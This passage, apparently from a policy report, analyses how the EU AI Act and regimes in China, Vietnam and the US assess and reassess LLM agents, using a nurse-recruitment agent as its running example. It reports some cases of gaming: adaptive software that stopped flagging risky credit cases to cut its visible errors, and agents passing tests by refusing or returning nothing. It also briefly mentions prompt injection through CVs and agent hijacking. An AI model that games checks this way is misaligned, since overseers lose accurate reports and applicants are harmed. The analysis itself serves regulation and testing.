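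The drafters have chosen general rules that apply across technologies. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft describes its requirements as applying to "a broad range of AI systems". A rule that providers must control changes can therefore cover a new prompt or tool as easily as a retrained model, and it won't become obsolete when agent designs change.

General standards work better for quality management than for testing. Two firms could follow the same general clause on validation and produce results that aren't comparable, because one checks the agent's final message and the other checks the database, the mail server and the order of approvals. The drafters could keep the general standards and add agent-specific guidance on permissions, repeated runs and grading external effects. Until they do, each firm has to make these choices itself and explain them in its file.

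### Whether the law should set a pass mark

The Act sets no numerical pass mark. Providers choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

A fixed number would limit the discretion of a firm that assesses its own product. At present, one provider could allow 1% wrong rejections and a competitor 5%, and both could call their limits appropriate. Employers would struggle to compare the two agents, and an authority would have to argue about the limit before it could argue about the result. Small firms might also welcome a clear target.

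But a single number would mean little without a description of the cases it was measured on. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects 0.5% of qualified nurses with domestic licences and 10% of those with foreign ones. Its overall rate of wrongful rejection would be about 0.6% at a hospital where 1% of qualified applicants have foreign licences, and 2.4% at a hospital where 20% do. If the legal limit were 1%, the same agent would pass at the first hospital and fail at the second.

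The Act also covers systems as different as exam grading and border control, where errors have different consequences. Even within recruitment, the limit on wrongly rejecting qualified nurses should differ from the limit on letting unlicensed ones through. An official limit could also discourage firms from improving an agent that already meets it.

A better compromise would be to standardise the measurement first. A standard could require separate rates for each kind of error and each affected group, a minimum confidence level, and a mix of cases that someone other than the provider has checked. Article 15 already directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Regulators could set numerical thresholds for specific uses once they had comparable results, though they would also need a supply of fresh test cases.

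## When a changed agent must be assessed again

The firm's declaration of conformity covers one configuration of the recruitment agent, and few agents keep the same configuration for long. The firm first sells the agent in January 2028. By that summer, it wants to reword a prompt and add a tool, the model's supplier has announced a new version, and the agent has months of notes on past vacancies. For each change, the firm must decide whether the January assessment still holds.

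### The legal test

The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which Ferrario (2026) quotes in full in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the requirement applies even if the system stays with its current user and nobody sells it again.

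Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after the sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file. This exception mentions only learning systems, but the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes any change the provider planned. The recruitment firm can therefore plan changes too, even though its rented model doesn't learn from use. American medical-device rules contain a similar mechanism.

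The phrase "affects compliance" is harder to apply. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page reproduces an explanatory recital that sets a lower threshold, under which a provider should treat a system as new if an unplanned change "may affect" its compliance. Almost any prompt edit may do that. Under the article, which is the binding text, the question is whether compliance *is* affected. The firm usually can't know that until it has tested the new version, so the tests help decide the legal question.

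*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how this applies to AI.

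Reassessing the recruitment agent means repeating internal control, so the firm doesn't have to wait for a notified body. But the firm also decides whether a change is substantial, and no outsider has to confirm a decision that it isn't.

### Five changes to the recruitment agent

| Change | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | New wording for letters, within limits set in the technical file | An instruction to judge foreign licences, which the agent used to refer to recruiters |
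| New model version | A replacement the firm planned for, which passes the tests named in the plan | An unplanned replacement that raises the rate of wrong rejections |
| New tool | A licence-register search that the firm tested and documented in January | Analysis of applicants' video interviews |
| Accumulated memory | Notes of a fixed kind and size, tested in advance | Notes that change who gets rejected in ways nobody tested |
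| Supplier's silent update | No measurable effect on any requirement | Error rates outside the assessed limits |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether an agent must be assessed again. Deleting one sentence could remove the referral of foreign licences, while a complete rewrite of the letters might change nothing that matters. Schnurr's suggested list of changes to examine includes new safety filters, new arrangements for human oversight, and prompts that unlock new abilities.

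Schnurr also works through a recruitment example. A retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the system to all its job openings, retrains it on a fresh year of applications or adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist can alter the risk even if the code stays the same.

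The firm can avoid some reassessments by describing a wide range of changes in January, and Schnurr calls the breadth of that first assessment a strategic choice. But the exception for learning systems covers only changes that the provider determined in advance and, according to the recital, also assessed. A sentence such as "the model may be replaced at any time" meets neither requirement. A usable plan for a new model would name the tests, the pass marks and the person who approves the replacement.

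The firm doesn't know when a silent update will happen or what it will change, but it can plan how to detect one. For example, it could keep 60 applications on which the agent has always made the same decision and run the agent on them every night. If an update changes 5% of such decisions, one night's run has a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. If a difference appears, recruiters could take over until the firm has tested the new model.

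It is also unclear who made the modification. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so on a literal reading the model's supplier could become the provider of a recruitment agent it does not know about. A more sensible reading is that the firm remains responsible, because it chose to build on a model that others can change.

### Drift while the agent runs

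Unlike the other changes, memory builds up without anyone installing it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change in use. Choosing among documented tools or looking up documents is normal operation if the provider tested it beforehand. Learning that updates the model's weights may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up memory that gradually changes how it works.

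Suppose recruiters at one hospital often turn down nurses who live far away. The recruitment agent notes this after each vacancy and begins to rank such nurses lower. The notes together cause this change, without anyone editing a prompt.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. Their argument has three premises:

1. A high-risk system must stay within the limits of its assessment while in use, and its provider must be able to show that it does.
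2. A provider that can't trace drift can't tell a real shift from ordinary variation between runs, and so can't show this.
3. Today's agents don't naturally keep the records needed to trace drift.

The duty to show continued compliance has good support in the Act. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Article 12 requires logs that help identify substantial modifications. Nannini and colleagues go further than the Act when they ask for a record of every proposed action, the human decision on it and the reasons. The Act doesn't list these fields for recruitment systems. They also call their conclusion "the current legal position", but the high-risk duties didn't yet apply when they published it in April 2026. For recruitment systems, those duties start in December 2027.

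The inference from "can't trace" to "can't show" is weaker, because a provider can detect a shift in an agent's behavior without knowing its cause. Suppose independent reviewers check 200 randomly chosen decisions each month, and six or more errors trigger an alarm. If the true error rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs in 1.6% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first month is 94%. If it only doubles to 2%, the chance is 21%, and a drift confined to a small group of applicants could go unnoticed for much longer. Monitoring can therefore support a claim about common errors, but for rare or subtle ones Nannini and colleagues are largely right that the provider needs to know what changed inside the agent.

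Nannini and colleagues cite work by Rath that measured three kinds of drift in current multi-agent systems, and they argue that present monitoring tools aren't designed to detect such irregular drift. This evidence comes from a difficult class of systems. A single recruitment agent can avoid much of the problem by deleting its notes after each vacancy, though it then loses whatever it had learned.

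They also describe a minimum standard that would make drift traceable. The provider saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compares its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassesses the agent when a measure crosses a threshold. The provider also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the test in Article 3(23). The conclusion therefore rules out agents built without such records, not all agents with memory.

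With saved versions, the firm could run the same applications with January's empty memory and with July's notes. If distant nurses rank lower only with the notes, the notes are the cause. The notes can also contain personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority expects agents' memory to be separated by user, kept for a limited time and erasable. Deleting one applicant's data could therefore change the agent's behaviour again.

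### Whether the Act assumes a stable system

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes clearly bounded systems with stable risks and clearly separate roles for dividing responsibility, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. Nannini and colleagues add that the Blue Guide's test was written for separate events such as software patches, whereas an agent's behaviour can change continuously.

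Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if someone makes it available or puts it into service, and it is unclear whether this happens when a deployed agent drifts. Article 43(4) of the Act resolves this doubt because it applies even when the current user keeps using the system.

The Act provides for change. Ferrario describes the first assessment as a baseline, monitoring after the sale as a check against it, and a substantial modification as the point where the law treats the system as a new one. Planned changes and monitoring can cover much of what an agent does, as long as the agent is always compared with the original baseline. Thirty updates that each lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points would all pass a test that allows a one-point loss from the previous version, but together they would lower accuracy by six points.

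In Ferrario's own, harder example, an emergency department uses a system to sort patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes its explanations, while hospital engineers make their own modifications. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario would compare all the properties that made the system trustworthy, including fairness and explanations. On that view, it has probably become a new system, unless the provider planned for these changes.

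The reply is weaker when the agent stays the same but its surroundings change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Article 3(23) covers a change *to an AI system*, so moving an unchanged agent to a new customer within its stated purpose probably isn't a substantial modification, even if the results are very different. The provider then has to rely on the limits in its instructions and on monitoring.

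### A gate for planned changes in credit screening

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a design that lets agents that screen people and companies in a credit process adapt while keeping the changes under control. The model's weights stay fixed, and software may change only the harness, meaning the instructions, the logic of tool calls and the combination of small, separately testable components. Each change is then a visible edit that someone can test and reverse.

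The system works as follows when a regulator reinterprets a rule:

1. The compliance staff write the new interpretation as an executable rule, and the software uses it to relabel past cases.
2. A local loop looks for common errors and proposes small edits to the component responsible.
3. If three rounds of edits fail, a second loop proposes replacing the component with another from a fixed library.
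4. Every proposal goes through the same gate, which tests it on relabelled past cases and records the decision before anything is deployed.

The gate compares the old and new versions on the same cases. For the kind of error under repair, let b be the number of cases that only the new version gets right, c the number that only the old one gets right, and n the number in which such an error is possible. The improvement is:

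g = (b − c) / n

A change passes the gate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g is above zero and the new version gets wrong at most 0.5% of the cases the old version got right.

In one example, the software proposed to stop treating a formal designation, such as a place on an official list, as a reason to flag someone. Among 4,561 harmless cases, the change removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors because the system cleared people it should have flagged, and the gate rejected the change.

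Akhtyamov simulated three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity, ten times each. Staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they could easily see false alarms but not most of the missed cases. The table gives average results for one medium-sized change, after which bad press coverage alone no longer justified a flag.

| Version | Harmless cases flagged | Cases wrongly cleared |
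|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Adaptation without the gate | 2.0% | 79.7% |
| Adaptation with the gate | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Gate using the old labels | 36.9% | 1.8% |

Without the gate, the software accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, and the easiest way to do that was to stop flagging cases. Across all 90 simulations, it made 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of them it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. With the gate, it accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of them harmful. When the gate used labels from before the rule change, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times.

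The same problem exists in recruitment. Recruiters check every rejection but may rarely check the applicants marked as eligible. An agent that learned only from their corrections could improve its record by never rejecting anyone, including unlicensed nurses.

The gate also blocked good changes. For the most severe structural change, the system recovered in only five of ten simulations, because random errors pushed the correct replacement over the 0.5% limit. When the limit was raised to 1%, the system recovered in all ten and the gate let through no harmful change.

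The simulation provides little evidence of how well the design would work with real agents. It used no language model. The agent was a fixed rule with a 2% random error rate, and a random search proposed edits from a prepared library that already contained the right answer. The absence of harmful admissions is also weak evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the cases used to check for harm came from the same stream as the gate's own. The comparison with the ungated version is more informative. The simulation included no test of discrimination, no regulator has reviewed the design, and the design doesn't protect against a supplier changing the underlying model.

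Akhtyamov argues that a provider could put the permitted edits, the library and the gate's rule in the technical file, so that later changes count as planned under Article 43(4). This is plausible because the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that edits its own harness even if its weights never change. The argument is easier to defend for a short list of prepared edits than for a language model that writes free text, because the provider can't assess every sentence the model might write.

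### Testing the new version against the old

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects a modification leaves unaffected. This saves less work for a language model than for a lift, because a new instruction about the tone of letters could change how the agent reads a licence. After every change, the recruitment firm should therefore rerun a short core set of tests covering licence decisions, approvals, foreign-licence referrals and paired names, and add tests specific to the change.

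| Change | Tests to add to the core set |
|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Reworded instructions; any task the edited passage mentions |
| New model version or silent update | The full set, including CVs with hidden instructions |
| New tool | Forbidden uses, tool faults, harmful sequences of actions, the stop test |
| Accumulated memory | The same applications with empty and full memory, and in a different order |

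The firm should test both versions on the same applications so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Suppose it keeps 800 applications for this purpose, many of which caused trouble in the past. The old version gets 780 right. The new version corrects 14 of the 20 errors but makes four others. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably better.

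Akhtyamov's gate would still reject the change, since four new errors in 780 cases is just over 0.5%. The firm should read those four cases before deciding. If they all concern nurses with two surnames, halving the total errors doesn't make the change acceptable. If they have nothing in common, the errors may be due to chance, which the firm can check by running both versions on those cases several more times. Running the old version twice on all 800 applications would show how often its answers vary between runs.

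In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) measured how a small language model's behaviour shifted after they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on harmful medical advice. They gave the old and new versions the same 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and counted how often each recommended immediate care. The old version did so in 29.0% of cases. The new version's rate was lower by between 8.6 and 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The estimated fall exceeded the ten-point threshold they had set for a shift, although the interval includes falls slightly below ten points.

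They also used the same settings to train a placebo version on correct medical advice, and its rate didn't change significantly. This suggests that the content of the harmful advice, not the extra training itself, caused the fall. The researchers set out to produce a bad model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. The recruitment firm could still easily copy the method, using as its placebo an edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "applicant" with "candidate" throughout the prompt.

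The firm can use old applications to find differences between the versions, but the developers have seen them, so it needs new applications to renew the claim that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified nurses. It also has to run the old version before the supplier retires the old model, because afterwards only the stored results remain.

### Changes that users need to know about

A change to an agent can be too small to require a new assessment and still cause its users to make mistakes. Suppose recruiters have learned that an agent ranking nurses undervalues part-time experience, so they move part-time nurses up the list. If an update fixes the fault and the recruiters don't know, they will keep making the correction and favour part-time nurses.

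In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use that term for cases in which users can't understand why the same input gives a different output after an update. The information that would explain the change may not exist, may be in a file the user never sees, or may be too technical to help. They point out that many permitted updates have this effect, so complying with the rules on substantial modification doesn't prevent it.

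Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose two thresholds. A change that reaches the higher one needs reassessment or a rollback, and users should be told about any change that reaches the lower one. The framework is conceptual and leaves each provider to set the numbers. For the recruitment agent, the firm could notify recruiters whenever an update moves any group of applicants by more than two places on average, and show them a few applications ranked by both versions.

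Other software may also depend on the agent. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital system that estimates surgical risk receives a planned update that improves its accuracy. A second system, which uses those estimates to set alarm levels for patients on the ward, may then perform worse even though nobody changed it. An employer that feeds the agent's rankings into an interview scheduler could have the same problem.

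### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and to use it to evaluate continued compliance. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so the firm has to write it before the first sale. For the recruitment agent, useful data would include rejections that recruiters overturned, complaints from applicants, and random checks of applicants the agent marked as eligible. Employers hold much of this data, so the firm should secure access to it by contract.

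Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the agent had rejected nurses because of their ethnic origin, the firm would have to report this to the national authority. It would have to do so once it had established a link to the agent or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The firm would also have to investigate and correct the fault, but until it had told the authority, it could not alter the agent in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who fix the prompt before then could therefore break the law and destroy evidence, unless they first save the faulty configuration and the agent's memory.

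An incident at one hospital may also mean that the agent is unsafe at the others. Ferrario notes that the Act has no test for when two copies of a stand-alone system count as the same. If the copies' configuration digests match, the firm would have good reason to extend a correction to every hospital. But if each copy has built up its own notes, the firm would have to rerun the applications behind the incident with each hospital's memory to see which copies share the fault.

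## Pre-deployment assessment under other regimes

The recruitment firm now wants to sell its agent outside the EU, where its declaration of conformity has no legal force. Most other governments don't require an assessment before an agent goes into use. Three regimes do require one for some systems: China's rules on public generative AI services, Vietnam's AI law and American review of medical devices.

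| Question | China: public generative AI services | Vietnam: high-risk AI systems | United States: medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the assessment cover? | Training data, the model's output and safety measures | The system, its data, documents and human oversight | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use |
| Is approval necessary before use? | Yes, through a filing, if the service could influence public opinion | A completed assessment, with outside certification for a few systems | Yes for most medium- and high-risk devices |
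| Who tests? | The provider, then the regulator | The provider or an outside assessment body | The manufacturer; the regulator reviews the evidence |
| Is there a numerical threshold? | Yes | Not in the law | Only for particular devices |
| What happens after a change? | A new in-house assessment if the update is important | A new assessment if the change is significant | A new submission if the change is significant, unless an approved plan covers it |
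| Does it reach agents? | Mainly through what they write to the public | Yes, if their use is on the official list | Yes, if they diagnose or treat patients |

### China's question banks and pass marks

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator may take down services that skip the filing.

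The numbers come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It supports the filing process and lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The provider builds banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them.

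| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automatic ones | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test prevents a model from passing by refusing every question, which would earn it perfect scores on the first two. On τ-bench, an agent passed many tasks in a similar way, by returning nothing. The questions the model must answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, religion, ethnicity and gender, so a provider can't pass by making the model avoid those subjects.

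The 90% mark applies to the observed score, with no margin for chance. If the 1,000 questions were independent draws, a model that gave unsafe answers 11% of the time would pass one of the two checks about 17% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, the standard could allow only about 84 unsafe answers instead of 100.

A model can also fail completely on some subjects and still get a high average score. The bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, so a model could give an unsafe answer to every question about age, gender and health discrimination and still score about 92.5% if it answered everything else safely.

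The standard tests the model's output before any filter or other software processes it. This makes the test harder to pass with a keyword filter, but it leaves out the harness, so the recruitment agent could send a politely worded rejection to the wrong nurse without failing any question. The firm probably doesn't need to file, because the 2023 rules exclude services that a company doesn't offer to the public. A version that job seekers could use directly might need a filing.

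The provider must repeat its own safety assessment after important updates to the model. The standard doesn't define "important", so providers have some discretion over when to reassess, as they do under the EU's rules on substantial modification. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, find it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given how hard its companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

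On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government agencies published a policy that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as China's first to treat agents as a separate subject of governance. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The policy aims for 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, so the authorities will have to develop the controls while use is growing fast.

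On 1 July, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines on deploying and using agents. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* notes that they address the organisations that do so. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that they call for a security assessment before an agent goes into use. The guidelines come closer than the question banks to assessing the recruitment agent itself, but they are not a licensing scheme, and the employer would have to do much of the assessment work.

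### Vietnam's conformity assessment

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025), in force since March 2026, is the closest of the three to the EU's and uses almost the same definitions of AI system, provider and deployer. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any high- or medium-risk classification before the system is used.

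Viet Nam makes a conformity assessment a "prerequisite" for putting a high-risk system into service, according to the official English translation from Viet Nam Government News. The assessment checks the provider's risk management, data, technical file, logs, human oversight and incident handling. For systems on a special list, a registered or recognised outside body must carry it out. For other high-risk systems, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

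In Vietnam, an AI system's high-risk status depends on a list issued by the prime minister. The English translation of *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. Only six need outside certification, including a system that stops someone's benefit payments on suspicion of fraud without independent verification first.

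Recruitment isn't on the list, so the firm's agent needs no conformity assessment in Vietnam. It could still count as medium-risk if applicants don't realise that software writes its emails. The firm would then have to notify the ministry and make clear to applicants that they are dealing with an AI system.

Many entries apply only if no person approves the system's decision. An agent that decides on large loans is high-risk only if it makes the final decision without a credit officer's independent approval. This gives banks a reason to keep people involved, but also to add an approver who approves every case without reviewing it. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, the recruitment agent is high-risk even though a recruiter approves each rejection.

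The list is also narrower than some people expected. Tuan and Sanyal, who included Vietnamese banking and insurance in their pilot test, wrote in June that the law classified AI in both sectors as high-risk. The list, published at the end of that month, has two entries for banking and none for insurance.

Vietnam's pre-deployment assessment requirement does not yet fully apply. The list took effect on 15 August 2026, and a listed system that goes into operation within six months of that date has until 1 March 2027 to comply. Older systems in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027.

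Vietnam's AI law sets no pass mark. In June 2026, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins was still waiting for guidance on how to carry out the assessments (*Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026). Without that guidance, two providers could assess similar agents by very different methods. Providers need a new assessment after a significant change, which the implementing decree limits to material changes that affect the original result. As in the EU, this leaves providers uncertain about which changes require a new assessment.

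### American medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medium- and high-risk medical devices before sale. Software of any architecture counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This definition can include LLM agents, but it excludes agents intended only for recruitment, even if a hospital uses them.

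The US Congress excluded some software that only advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation themselves. An agent that adjusted an infusion pump's dose on its own would not qualify for the exclusion.

The route to market depends on the device's risk and novelty. A manufacturer can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may be hard for a new kind of agent. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through a separate classification procedure, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. In each case the manufacturer normally runs the tests and FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence is sufficient, whereas the recruitment firm under internal control makes that decision itself.

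The FDA has no general accuracy threshold for AI, but a trial can set one for a particular device. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its trial had a goal of 85% sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease that the system identifies. The system met the goal with a sensitivity of about 87%, but the confidence interval extended down to about 82%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%.

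In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers a way to get changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA guidance divides the plan for AI devices into three parts, which could look like this for an agent that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent patients up the queue:

1. **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the image model on scans from two more brands of scanner.
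2. **The method.** It will test each new version on 2,000 scans that nobody used in development. Sensitivity may not fall by more than one percentage point for any scanner brand or age group, and the old version must remain available.
3. **The impact.** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the method controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release each new version that complies with it without another submission. A version that misses the sensitivity limit falls outside the plan. So does a new tool that lets the agent cancel appointments, because the plan describes only retraining.

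The EU and the American procedure for medical devices both let providers plan changes in advance. Under the EU's internal control, a provider such as a recruitment firm doesn't need anyone outside the firm to agree that its plan is specific enough, while the American procedure requires that outside check. The American procedure still doesn't help much when a supplier updates a rented model without notice, because the manufacturer has to test a new version before patients encounter it.

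### Rules that reach the recruitment agent without approving it

The recruitment firm's American customers face New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

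The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the agent shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit law covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in the decision, so an employer may not need an audit if recruiters give the agent's ranking no more weight than their other criteria.

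South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems that significantly affect people's rights in areas such as hiring, so the recruitment agent would probably qualify. The provider must decide whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the provider must manage risks, ensure human oversight, be able to explain the system's results and document these measures. The Act encourages providers to obtain certification beforehand but doesn't make it a condition of sale, and the government has announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

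Akhtyamov notes that American bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. A bank that uses an agent to screen loan applicants must still obey lending law, but the guidance no longer gives banks a common way to validate the agent.

### Laws for frontier developers

Several new American rules that sound like pre-deployment assessment apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The recruitment firm's model supplier may be a frontier developer, but the firm and the employers that use its agent are not.

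| Measure | What developers must do | Does the government approve a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
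| White House accord of September 2026 | Form internal safety teams; hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | No; the commitments are voluntary |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of such companies. An audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own safety framework, which outsiders could not learn from its published promises alone. But an annual audit of a developer doesn't examine each agent that other firms build on its models, and it may come months after a model's release.

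Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the White House deadline for hiring external auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month earlier.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations and let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Such a review could give the recruitment firm better information about its model, but like the supplier's own tests, it wouldn't cover the agent.

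### Singapore, the Consensus and NIST

Singapore has voluntary guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The government's technology agency has another framework, which assesses an agent by its capabilities, such as reasoning, interacting with people or operating other systems. Under that approach, the recruitment agent's ability to email applicants would call for more controls than its ability to rank them.

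In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, the outcome of a meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A companion report sets out ten principles for agents. Under one of them, "validated deployment", an organisation should match its tests and release criteria to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. The organisation should apply the same criteria to updates and withdrawal.

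The principle divides the work among several parties. The agent's developer builds the test environment and graders. The deployer decides how much autonomy the agent gets and when that should change. Outside evaluators check whether the agent meets the criteria in realistic conditions. Each hospital would therefore set its own conditions for letting the recruitment agent send rejections, instead of relying entirely on the firm's first test.

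This approach can also reduce an agent's autonomy. The companion report describes guidance from Amazon's cloud business in which systems start with mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event. For example, if someone hid instructions in a batch of CVs, the recruitment agent could go back to just ranking candidates while the firm investigated.

Governments and companies seem to agree that someone should validate an agent in its operating context, but few make this a legal condition of use. Bengio and colleagues write that validated deployment is becoming a "structured obligation" across major frameworks, but their examples support a weaker claim. Their American example is a voluntary NIST framework that recommends minimum performance levels and an explicit decision to go ahead or stop. Their EU example is the procedure for real-world testing, not the conformity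 assessment itself.

NIST's newer work on agents could eventually supply tests for pre-deployment assessment. In February 2026, NIST launched an agent standards initiative covering identity, security and interoperability. Its AI centre has also worked on evaluating agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent through the material it reads. The centre found that defences that resist known attacks can fail against new ones. None of this work gives NIST the power to approve an agent. An identity standard could help show which agent sent a rejection email, but not whether the rejection was correct.

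### Reusing one evidence file

The recruitment firm can avoid starting again in each country if it keeps its evidence separate from the legal forms. Vietnam's decree helps because it recognises equivalent international technical documentation and lets a data-protection assessment replace or form part of the risk classification file. Results from a Vietnamese regulatory sandbox can also support recognition of a conformity assessment.

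| Evidence in the EU file | What the firm can reuse | What it has to add or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest, system description and test logs | Almost everything, in any regime that examines the agent | Translations; changes to the configuration for a local customer |
| Tests for wrong rejections | The graders, statistical method and pass criteria | New applications with local licences, languages and a realistic mix of cases |
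| Stop test and CVs with hidden instructions | Most of the tests | Checks of the local database and mail server |
| Paired CVs | The test method, as evidence of bias | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity for a New York City audit |
| Plan for future changes | The list of changes, tests and limits | Acceptance by whoever has legal authority to approve it |
| EU declaration of conformity | Its description of the system | A new legal assessment or declaration wherever one is mandatory |

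The Chinese question banks are the hardest to reuse under other regimes. Their questions on discrimination might reveal offensive language in the agent's emails, but their questions on China's "socialist core values" meet no requirement in the other regimes. Similarly, 437 correct decisions about nursing licences would not count towards China's 90% pass mark.

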